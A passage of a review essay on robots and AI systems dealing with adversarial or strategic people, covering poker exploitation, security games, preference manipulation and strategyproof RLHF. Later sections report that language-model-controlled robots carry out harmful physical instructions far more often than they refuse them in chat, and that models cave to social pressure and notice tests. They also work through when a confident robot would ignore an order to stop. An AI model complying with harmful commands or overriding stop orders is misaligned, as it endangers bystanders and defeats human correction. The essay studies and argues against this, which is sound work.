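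Ganzfried and Sandholm's methods need at least one exact equilibrium strategy, and nobody can compute one for a game as large as no-limit Texas Hold'em, which has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points. Jeary and Turrini adapt the methods to start from an approximate equilibrium. The adapted methods guarantee the worst-case payoff of that starting strategy instead of the value of the game.

### Checking a strategy before playing it

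Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, made safety independent of the model's quality. Their program counts the opponent's actions and treats a habit as a weakness only when the evidence clearly places it outside equilibrium play. It then computes restricted responses for several values of *p*. Before playing one, it calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against that complete strategy, and discards the strategy if that amount exceeds a set limit. A wrong or manipulated model can therefore reduce the program's winnings, but it can't raise the expected loss above the limit.

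This guarantee is stronger than the one in the Deception Game, which depended on the robot's inferences being good enough. Li and Huang tested it on three small games, including a miniature form of poker called Leduc hold'em. No strategy exceeded its limit across the 36,000 hands they checked. In Leduc, against 24 scripted opponents, the program gained 6.2 times as much as one that waited for proof of a profit before exploiting anyone. Against one opponent with many small weaknesses, a restricted response with *p* = 0.5 captured 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability.

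They also tried mixing the equilibrium strategy with a best response, as in the rock-paper-scissors example. With the same model and *p*, the mixture could lose 2.04 chips a hand, nearly 14 times the limit.

Two things make this hard to transfer to a robot. First, the program has to compute a perfect opponent's reply to its whole strategy, which is feasible in a small card game but not in a long encounter between cars. Second, it needs enough observations to confirm a weakness. In a larger version of Leduc, short matches often ended before the program could do so, so it stayed close to equilibrium and gained little. A robot that meets a driver for a few seconds would have the same problem, unless it learned from many drivers and assumed the next one was similar.

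### When the game is not zero-sum

Most encounters with robots are not zero-sum, so only part of this theory applies to them. A robot still has a guaranteed value and can limit how far a plan might fall below it, but that value may be much lower than what the robot would get with ordinary people. In the merging game, where the driver can see what the robot does, a robot that always waits is guaranteed 0 and gets 1 with an ordinary driver. If it merges with probability *q*, it averages 1 + 2*q* with an ordinary driver and −10*q* with a fully hostile one. A permitted loss of 0.1 therefore lets it merge once in 100 encounters, for an average gain of 0.02, compared with 0.05 for the same allowance in rock-paper-scissors. If a crash scored −1,000 instead of −10, the gain would fall to 0.0002.

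These limits also apply to averages. A poker player can make up for a bad hand with later ones, and the gifts method lets a player risk earlier winnings. But merging well 1,000 times would not make it acceptable for a robot to crash once. A safety monitor is better suited to preventing physical harm because it limits what can happen in each encounter. The poker methods are more suitable where a loss is only time or money, as with a delivery robot choosing a route or an AI shopkeeper setting prices.

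An equilibrium strategy is also no longer a safe default. In the merging game, "merge" is the robot's strategy in one equilibrium, but the robot gets −10 if the driver doesn't play their strategy from the same equilibrium.

Damer and Gini (2017), in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, point out that an opponent who maximizes their own payoff also minimizes the player's in a zero-sum game, but need not do so in other games. For example, a self-interested driver yields once the robot has merged, while a hostile driver hits it. If a restricted response assumes that a driver who departs from the model will best-respond, it protects the robot from a driver who is cleverer than expected, but not from a hostile one.

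A limit on exploitability can also become meaningless. Damer and Gini consider an opponent with a punishing move that hurts the player equally whatever the player does. Suppose a driver could ram the robot, leaving it with a payoff of −10 whether it merged or waited. The robot's guaranteed value would then be −10. Always merging could do no worse, so that policy would have zero exploitability and the limit would permit it.

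Their own method guards against the self-interested opponent and the worst case separately. The player chooses the strategy *s* that maximises

*w* × *U*(*s*, predicted play) + (1 − *w*) × *U*(*s*, opponent's best response to *s*)

subject to *U*(*s*, *m*) ≥ guaranteed value − *r*, for every move *m* the opponent could make

*U* is the player's average payoff, *w* is its confidence in the prediction, and *r* is the permitted loss. The second term treats the player as the leader in a Stackelberg game, as the merging planner does. In the merging game, only the limit *r* restrains the robot, because the prediction and the self-interested driver both favour merging. The limit can still be useless if the opponent has a punishing move.

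*Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes a similar approach for games with several opponents, in which each opponent follows their own model with some probability and otherwise best-responds. A robot could use this to trust some drivers more than others, though someone would still have to set the probabilities.

### How people behave as attackers

So far the worst case has been a perfect opponent. Real adversaries are people, and a defender who knew their typical mistakes could do better than one who prepared for perfection. Researchers have tested this in *security games*. A defender has too few guards to cover every target, so they assign guards at random, with a chosen probability for each target. The attacker sees the probabilities but not the day's assignment, and picks one target. If a target has a guard with probability *x*, the attacker's average payoff from attacking it is

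*x* × penalty for being caught + (1 − *x*) × reward for getting through

The defender leads and the attacker follows, so the standard solution uses the same best-response model as the merging planner. That solution can fail badly when the attacker is nearly indifferent between targets. If attacking one gate is worth 1.51 on average and attacking another is worth 1.50, a real person might choose either. But the model assumes a perfect attacker, who always chooses the first, so the defender can leave the second weakly guarded even if an attack there would be ten times as damaging.

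Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, describe an online game based on the eight terminals of Los Angeles International Airport. Players choose one of eight gates to attack, knowing that guards protect three of them. In one round, the first gate had a guard with probability 0.59. Attacking it was worth 8 if the player got through and −3 if the player was caught, or about 1.5 on average.

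COBRA, which James Pita and others published in 2010, was the first human model to do well. It assumes that people misjudge the probabilities in a predictable way and may settle for a target slightly worse than the best. In experiments with people, it performed best of the defences Yang and colleagues knew of before their own work, while the defence designed for a perfect attacker did poorly.

Yang and colleagues first reported their alternatives in 2011 and tested more in the 2013 paper. Some used *prospect theory*, in which people overestimate small probabilities and feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain. Another used noisy rationality, and the defence based on it earned significantly more than COBRA.

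In 2012, Pita, John and colleagues cast doubt on that success in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*. Their defence, MATCH, ensures that when an attacker picks a target other than their best one, the defender loses no more from that choice than the attacker does. It doesn't try to predict the attacker's mistakes. MATCH beat the noisy-rationality defence in a comparison over more than 100 sets of payoffs, even after the researchers had fitted β to plenty of data.

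### A better model of the attacker

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, suspected that the noise was right but the reward was wrong. They replaced the attacker's average payoff with a simple weighted sum:

attractiveness of a target = −9.85 × chance of a guard + 0.37 × reward + 0.15 × penalty

They learned the weights from 33 people. Under these weights, raising the chance of a guard by ten percentage points deters people as much as cutting the reward by about 2.7 points. The new model's predictions were statistically consistent with people's choices in 51 of 100 test games, compared with 8 for ordinary noisy rationality.

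They then compared defences in experiments with 547 people and 11,102 games. Most of the players were online workers who earned a bonus for doing well. Another 27 were current or former members of an elite Israeli military intelligence unit. Each comparison used 22 sets of payoffs, and the table shows how many sets gave each result.

| Attackers and game | Rival defence | New model significantly better | No significant difference | Rival significantly better |
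| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online workers, 8 targets | MATCH | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Online workers, 8 targets | MATCH using the new model | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | Defence for a perfect attacker | 19 | 3 | 0 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | MATCH | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets | MATCH | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, weights relearned | MATCH | 11 | 10 | 1 |

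Preparing for a perfect attacker was clearly worse, even against professionals. The experts were closer to perfect than the online workers, with a β of 0.91 compared with 0.77, but still far from it. The evidence that predicting people's mistakes works better than just limiting the damage is weaker. When Nguyen and colleagues added the new model of how attackers see a target to MATCH and used it to tune MATCH, most of the gap between the two defences disappeared. Accurate information about people seems to matter more than which defence uses it.

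Nguyen and colleagues chose payoffs for which the defences differed, so the results may exaggerate how often the choice of defence matters. The experiments also didn't test deception, because the defender had learned the weights from other people beforehand and no attacker could gain by misleading it. The researchers compared average rewards, which don't show how much a perfect attacker could gain against a defence designed for imperfect ones. An attacker who knew the weights could look for targets that the defender had left exposed because most people avoid them.

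Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to get. Los Angeles airport has used the ARMOR system to schedule its guards, and Yang and colleagues note that such systems typically assume perfectly rational attackers. An airport has too few attacks to check that assumption. Nguyen and colleagues expected fare evasion and forest protection to supply more data, and *When AI helps Wildlife Conservation* (Kar, 2017) addresses the problem of learning how adversaries behave in wildlife protection. Researchers can use such field records to test whether a model predicts where people will strike. It is harder to test whether the model beats the assumption of perfect rationality, because rangers can't repeat a season with a different patrol plan and the same poachers.

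### Learning from people who try to make the robot fail

A robot can also use adversarial people to find its weaknesses before somebody exploits them. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games*, had people try to pull objects out of a simulated robot's grip. The robot started with a neural network that had already learned to grasp other objects. It looked at an image from above, chose where and at what angle to grasp, and picked the object up. The person then pulled in one of six directions. The robot learned from the result:

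- 0 if it failed to pick the object up
- 1 if it kept hold of the object
- 1 − α if the person pulled it away

The constant α sets how much a successful pull counts against the grasp. Without a person pulling on the object, a grasp that barely held it would have scored the same as a firm one.

Twenty-five people took part, five for each of five objects, in sessions of about ten minutes and 45 grasps. The researchers told them to make the robot fail as often as possible, but didn't tell them it was learning from them. For comparison, one robot trained alone and another trained against a simulated adversary that learned which pulls worked. The researchers then tested each robot on 50 grasps, with a pull in a random direction after each. The table shows how often the robot still held the object after the pull. The figures for human adversaries are averages over five people.

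| Object | Trained alone | Simulated adversary | Human adversary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bottle | 4% | 38% | 40% |
| T-shape | 34% | 54% | 47% |
| Half-nut | 36% | 38% | 36% |
| Round nut | 40% | 50% | 46% |
| Stick | 18% | 54% | 67% |
| Average | 26% | 47% | 47% |

Training against people was significantly better than training alone (p = 0.001), although the benefit varied widely between objects. It was greatest for the bottle and the stick, which the robot could easily pick up without holding them firmly. The nuts had curved sides that gave a firm grip, so the robot found good grasps even when it trained alone.

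Duan and colleagues found no significant difference between human and simulated adversaries, though they had expected people to do better because people can see which way an object will slip. Seeing this didn't help with the bottle, because a weak grasp failed whichever way somebody pulled. People did better with the stick, which came loose only when pulled along its length. In a further test with all five objects in random positions, one of the researchers acted as the adversary for 200 grasps. The robot then held on in 34% of tests with a random pull, compared with 22% after training against the simulated adversary. This may show the value of an expert adversary, but the test used only one, who knew exactly how the robot learned.

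One participant stopped using the pulls that were difficult for the robot, apparently to help it. This probably made the training less useful, because the robot only learns that a grasp is weak when somebody defeats it. A hostile person who knew that the robot was learning could deliberately leave its weak grasps alone during training and attack them later. Since participants didn't know the robot was learning, we can't tell from the study how often people would try this.

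The robot's tests used random pulls, so they measure how well it copes with accidents better than how well it copes with a determined opponent. The researchers also fixed the strength of the pull so that it would break an unstable grasp but not a stable one. If people could have pulled as hard as they liked, they might have broken every grasp, leaving the robot no way to tell good ones from bad. Chaudhary and colleagues used regret to avoid the same problem in *Overcooked*.

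## Learning goals from people who may mislead

A merging car needs to predict the driver behind it, but it already has a destination. A household robot has to learn its goal from its user. Misleading the robot about that goal can do more harm than a driver's deceptive movement because it can affect everything the robot does afterwards, rather than a single merge.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a model of a robot that serves someone, which researchers now also call an *assistance game*. The person and the robot both receive the person's reward:

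reward for both = *R*(*x*, *u*_H, *u*_R; θ)

Only the person knows θ, which describes what they want. The robot updates its belief about θ as it watches the person. If it learns that the person wants coffee, for example, its goal is for the person to have coffee, not to get coffee for itself.

A person can't gain by misleading the robot in this game, because a robot with a false belief about θ will do a worse job of producing the reward they share. Teaching the robot can even be worth a small sacrifice. In an example by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, and the robot assumes that the person made whatever was worth most to them:

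| Person makes | Worth | Robot then makes | Worth | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two paperclips | 1.04 | 90 paperclips | 46.8 | 47.84 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The person gives up 0.04 by making one of each, but this shows the robot that they value the two items about equally, which gains them 3.2.

Economists study a similar problem between employers and employees, but employees have desires of their own. The robot in an assistance game has none, so any conflict between its behavior and the person's wishes comes from what it doesn't know.

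This is a reasonable model for one user with settled aims, such as someone showing a robot how to lay out their own kitchen, but a poor default for other people. A pedestrian has no reason to teach a delivery robot anything, because the robot isn't working for them. A customer haggling with an AI shopkeeper, as in Project Vend, may want the shopkeeper to believe something false. People who share a robot may each want it to put them first.

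A robot can learn the wrong goal even from a single user who has no wish to mislead it, because that user's aims may not be settled. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that people often answer questions without having a real opinion, or form one on the spot. When they removed the least consistent people from a set of ratings of AI responses, the majority judgment of what was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

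### Is the person teaching or just acting?

A robot that doesn't know whether people are teaching it has to decide how to interpret their actions. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares two kinds of people. A *literal* person just does the task well, while a *pedagogic* person chooses actions that will teach the robot what they want. The robot can expect either kind.

Their example is a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement but doesn't know whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to use either, but a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that the grass is allowed and sees someone take the pavement. A robot that expects literal behavior lowers the probability to 1/3. A robot that expects teaching lowers it to zero, because a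 teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. The second robot may have ruled out the truth if the person was only going for a walk, whereas the first has only learned less than it could have if the person was teaching.

Milli and Dragan prove that the same asymmetry holds in every game where the person and the robot share a payoff. From best to worst, the combinations are:

1. The person teaches, and the robot expects teaching.
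2. The person teaches, and the robot expects literal behavior.
3. The person acts literally, and the robot expects literal behavior.
4. The person acts literally, and the robot expects teaching.

The proof compares the four combinations in three steps. When the person teaches, a robot that expects teaching does at least as well as a literal-minded one, because it is best-responding to what the person really does. For the same reason, when the person doesn't teach, the literal-minded robot does at least as well as the one that expects teaching. The theorem also assumes that a person who teaches a literal-minded robot does no worse than one who doesn't. Wrongly expecting teaching is therefore a worse mistake than wrongly expecting none, much as overestimating a partner was in *Overcooked*.

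They checked this with data from 60 people who had crossed a grid of coloured tiles, some of which cost points. Some people earned points only for their own crossing. Others knew that a learner would see their route and that they would also earn whatever the learner earned. The robot had to work out from each route which colours were safe. A robot that expected teaching did significantly worse with people who were crossing only for themselves than a literal-minded robot did with teachers. The literal-minded robot even did slightly better with teachers, though not significantly.

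One reason is that people don't teach quite as the theory says. The teaching model fitted better than the literal one for only 70% of the people who had a reason to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%, while the other robot's accuracy hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, since a robot with 90% accuracy would still have come out ahead. Giving the robot a mixed model that predicted people better didn't help either. A model that predicts people's actions better can be worse for inferring their goals, because the robot uses it in reverse, working from actions back to goals, and small errors in prediction may make one goal look like another.

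The theorem covers only people who share the robot's payoff. A neighbour might instead want robots to stay off a lawn they are allowed to use. If the neighbour takes the pavement, a robot that expects people to teach it becomes certain that the lawn is off limits, while a robot that reads people literally keeps some doubt. But a neighbour who walks across a lawn that is off limits will completely fool both robots, so reading people literally limits the damage from only some lies.

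### Three users and one setting

Suppose three people share an office with a robot that sets the fan on a scale from 1 to 10. Their ideal settings are 2, 4 and 9, and each is less happy the further the fan is from their ideal. If they all ask for their ideal setting and the robot averages the requests, it picks 5. The third person can move the fan closer to 9 by asking for 10, which raises the average to 5.33.

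The others can misreport their preferences too. If everyone asks for whatever suits them best given the other requests, the requests settle at 1, 1 and 10, and the average is 4. That setting isn't much worse for anyone than the one honest requests would produce, but the robot now has false information about all three people. If it uses that information for anything else, such as choosing a fan for one user's home, it will choose badly.

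The robot could instead use the median, the middle request. With honest requests it picks 4, and it still picks 4 if the third user asks for 10. The third user can move the median only by asking for less than 4, and the first only by asking for more than 4. Either change would move the setting further from what that user wants. The second user already has their ideal setting. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, trace this property of the median to a classic result by the economist Hervé Moulin.

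The result depends on preferences having a single peak. Suppose the third user likes 9 best but prefers 2, where the fan is quiet, to 4, where it is noisy and barely cools the room. This user benefits from lying, because asking for 2 instead of 9 moves the median from 4 to 2.

There is a rule that rewards no lies whatever people's preferences look like. The robot draws a name at random and gives that person their ideal setting. Nobody can gain by asking for something else, because a request matters only when its author wins the draw. But this is hard on everyone who loses:

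| Rule | Setting if everyone is honest | Total distance from the three ideals | Can a lie pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 5 | 8 | Yes |
| Median | 4 | 7 | Only if someone's preferences have more than one peak |
| Random user | 2, 4 or 9 | 9.3 on average | No |

### Why no rule solves this in general

In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that the fan problem has no general solution. Suppose a rule has at least three possible outcomes, uses no chance, and has to work for any preferences. If nobody can gain by lying, then one person must be deciding everything. Gibbard later extended the theorem to rules that use chance. As *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (2015) explains, if such a rule also never picks an option when everyone prefers another, it must choose who decides by lottery.

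*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) applies Gibbard's theorem to robots. In a *multi-principal assistance game*, one robot serves several people and tries to maximise a combination of their rewards, such as the sum. Each person cares only about their own reward, so the game is no longer fully cooperative. People may reveal their preferences by doing a task while the robot watches, and their actions work like votes. Gibbard's theorem applies if they care much less about the task itself than about what the robot will do later.

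A common way to learn from several people is to find a reward function that reproduces the average of their demonstrations. Fickinger and colleagues calculated how one person could exploit this method in a small simulated grid with two people. Demonstrating honestly worked best when the two wanted similar things, but when they wanted different things, one of them did better by acting out a false preference.

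The calculation is the same as for the fan. To pull an average to a target, a person should demonstrate

number of people × target − sum of the others' demonstrations

For the third office worker, that is 3 × 9 − (2 + 4) = 21. The scale stops at 10, so the worker's best lie is 10. In a second paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) showed that a computer can quickly find the best false demonstration in larger problems too, so designers can't assume that manipulation is too hard to compute.

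### Making lies expensive

The same papers suggest a partial remedy: learning from actions that have consequences for the person who takes them. Suppose each office worker has to demonstrate a setting by sitting under the fan, and gives that time a weight of β relative to the time after the robot takes over. Demonstrating one step away from their ideal makes them worse off by β during the demonstration and moves the average by only 1/3 of a step, so honesty is best whenever β is above 1/3. With more users, each has less influence on the average, so a smaller β is enough.

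Fickinger and colleagues prove a general version, in which honesty is the best policy under any rule once β is large enough. They use it to explain why Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, began making racist comments within 24 hours. Tay learned from what people tweeted at it, and pranksters taught it to make the comments. Anonymous users risked almost nothing by sending such tweets. The paper argues that the problem would not have occurred if Tay had learned from people's work accounts. That is plausible for pranksters, but someone who is hostile, or who has a lot to gain from the robot's later behavior, might accept the risk.

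Honest demonstrations may still leave out what the robot needs to know. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option has the highest total, but neither person would demonstrate it. To find such compromises, the second paper proposes a robot that lets people choose repeatedly but gives them each option only the first time they pick it, so they also reveal their second and third choices.

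### Raters who want to steer a model

Companies train language models partly with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Human raters compare pairs of responses, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. The usual method assumes that raters follow the noisy-rationality formula. A single model then serves everybody, like the robot in the shared office. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes raters as becoming strategic agents once they understand how the system combines their answers.

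*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that we can put in terms of accuracy and brevity. Rater A cares only about accuracy, and rater B only about brevity. One response scores ½ on both. Another scores ¾ for accuracy and 0 for brevity. If both raters are honest, the first response wins with a total score of 1 to ¾. But if A pretends to dislike brevity as much as B likes it, their views on brevity cancel out and the second response wins. A's reward rises from ½ to ¾, and B's falls from ½ to 0.

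With more raters, a single liar can still make one existing method almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. A *strategyproof* method makes honesty every rater's best policy, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any such method with *k* raters may achieve only 1/*k* of the best possible total reward in the worst case. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. A strategyproof method may have to follow a single rater, which gives a low total reward when the others want the opposite.

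Their compromise estimates how much each rater cares about each feature, takes the median across raters for each feature, and chooses the model that does best under the least favourable estimates consistent with the data. Raters can still gain a little by lying because the estimates contain errors, but the limit on that gain halves each time the number of comparisons per rater quadruples.

This guarantee assumes that the model can vary each feature independently. The example of accuracy and brevity breaks this assumption, because the model can only gain accuracy by giving up brevity. Real responses often involve such trade-offs. The paper is also purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how the method would perform with real raters.

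### What honesty costs in practice

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, measured the price of the random-user rule on real preferences. For each question, the rule picks a person at random and answers as that person would. The researchers compared the result with the highest total welfare any model could have achieved:

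| What people were choosing between | Welfare lost under the random-user rule |
| --- | --- |
| Patients who need a kidney | 15.7% |
| Responses from a language model | 26.0% |
| Recipients of donated food | 31.0% |
| Outcomes of trolley problems | 41.8% |

The loss was smaller where majorities were larger. In theory it has no limit, because a few people may care intensely about something that most others mildly oppose, and the lottery will usually pick what the majority prefers. These percentages measure the loss under this rule when everyone tells the truth. To judge whether that loss is acceptable, a designer would also need to know how much damage liars would do under a different rule, which the study didn't measure.

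Ordinary RLHF is similar to this lottery. If the system pools all comparisons without tracking who made them, the trained model is, on average, as good or bad for each person as one that answers every question by copying a random rater. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove this for models that face the same mix of questions in use as in training. If raters always picked the response they preferred, they could not exaggerate, because each comparison would count as one vote.

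Real raters aren't perfectly consistent. Someone who slightly prefers one kind of response might pick it 60% of the time. If that person picks it every time, they have as much influence as someone who feels strongly. The system can't easily detect this lie, because the person looks like an unusually careful rater.

The system can later check the answers to some questions, such as whether a road was congested or a radio channel was free. For these, Hao and Duan give more influence to people whose past reports were accurate. This can reward honesty, for example when the penalty is based on squared error. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance of congestion then expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70%, and 0.30 for reporting 100%. In a simulation with five people, the most accurate one had over 90% of the influence after 500 rounds. Using the median report also keeps people honest here,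 but it doesn't give accurate people more influence over time. Hao and Duan's approach can't determine what a robot should value, because no sensor will later reveal the right answer.

There is little evidence on how often raters lie to steer a model. Hao and Duan cite findings that a substantial number of online workers give false answers to screening questions to get better-paid tasks. Those workers want money and may not care what the model learns.

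### Harmful instructions to robots run by language models

Robots increasingly use language models to turn instructions into movement, so a user can set the robot's goal by stating it. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but the training seems to carry over poorly to physical action. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) tested seven leading models in October. They refused 73% of harmful requests in text, but only 18% to 25% when controlling a simulated robot. On a physical robot, six models that directed the position of its grippers refused in 18% of 612 trials, and three that set the angles of its joints refused in 41% of 252.

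The models missed some dangers, and in other cases identified the danger but went ahead anyway. They often refused because they could not confidently identify an object, and less because of the harm the action would do. This is a weak safeguard against users who lie, since a model that misses visible dangers is unlikely to detect those a user deliberately hides.

Medical robots have similar problems. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on 270 harmful instructions in simulation, and the models complied with 54.4% on average. That average is a poor guide to how the best models behave, but leading models showed the same weakness in the October tests.

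Almost all of this evidence concerns obviously harmful instructions. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark, adds a test in which the user pushes back against the model. Its review of earlier work notes that language models may abandon correct answers under mild social pressure and can often tell when someone is testing them, which makes safety scores harder to trust. Researchers know much less about users who give a robot a false but innocent-sounding reason for a request. *Inspect Robots* (2026) may help because its reusable parts let researchers set up a new benchmark and run a first model on it in under two days.

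### The cost of suspecting your own user

In the assistance game, a robot has reason to accept correction because the person knows the goal and has no motive to mislead it. Making the robot trust its users less would weaken that reason.

Suppose a robot thinks there is an 80% chance that its plan is good for its user, and somebody tells it to stop. An honest user says this only if the plan is bad. A misleading person, such as an intruder posing as the user, says it either way. If *m* is the probability that the person is misleading, then

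chance that the plan is good, given the order to stop = 0.8*m* ÷ (0.8*m* + 0.2)

If the robot has no suspicion, this chance is zero and it stops. If a good plan gains as much as a bad one loses, the robot will ignore the order once *m* is above 1/4. A robot that is 95% sure of its plan will ignore the order once *m* is above 5%. So a more confident robot needs less suspicion to disobey, which is a problem because a robot that is confidently wrong is the one that most needs correcting.

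A designer can avoid much of this by treating an order to stop differently from other instructions. The robot could obey such an order without weighing whether the person is honest, and check for deception only when asked to do something risky. A liar who stops the robot usually wastes some time, which is less serious than the injury a risky action could cause. In some cases the robot should do something else before stopping, such as safely putting down a patient it is lifting. The robot also needs to recognize its users, because a delivery robot that stops for every passer-by who tells it to will be as easy to obstruct as one that always gives way.
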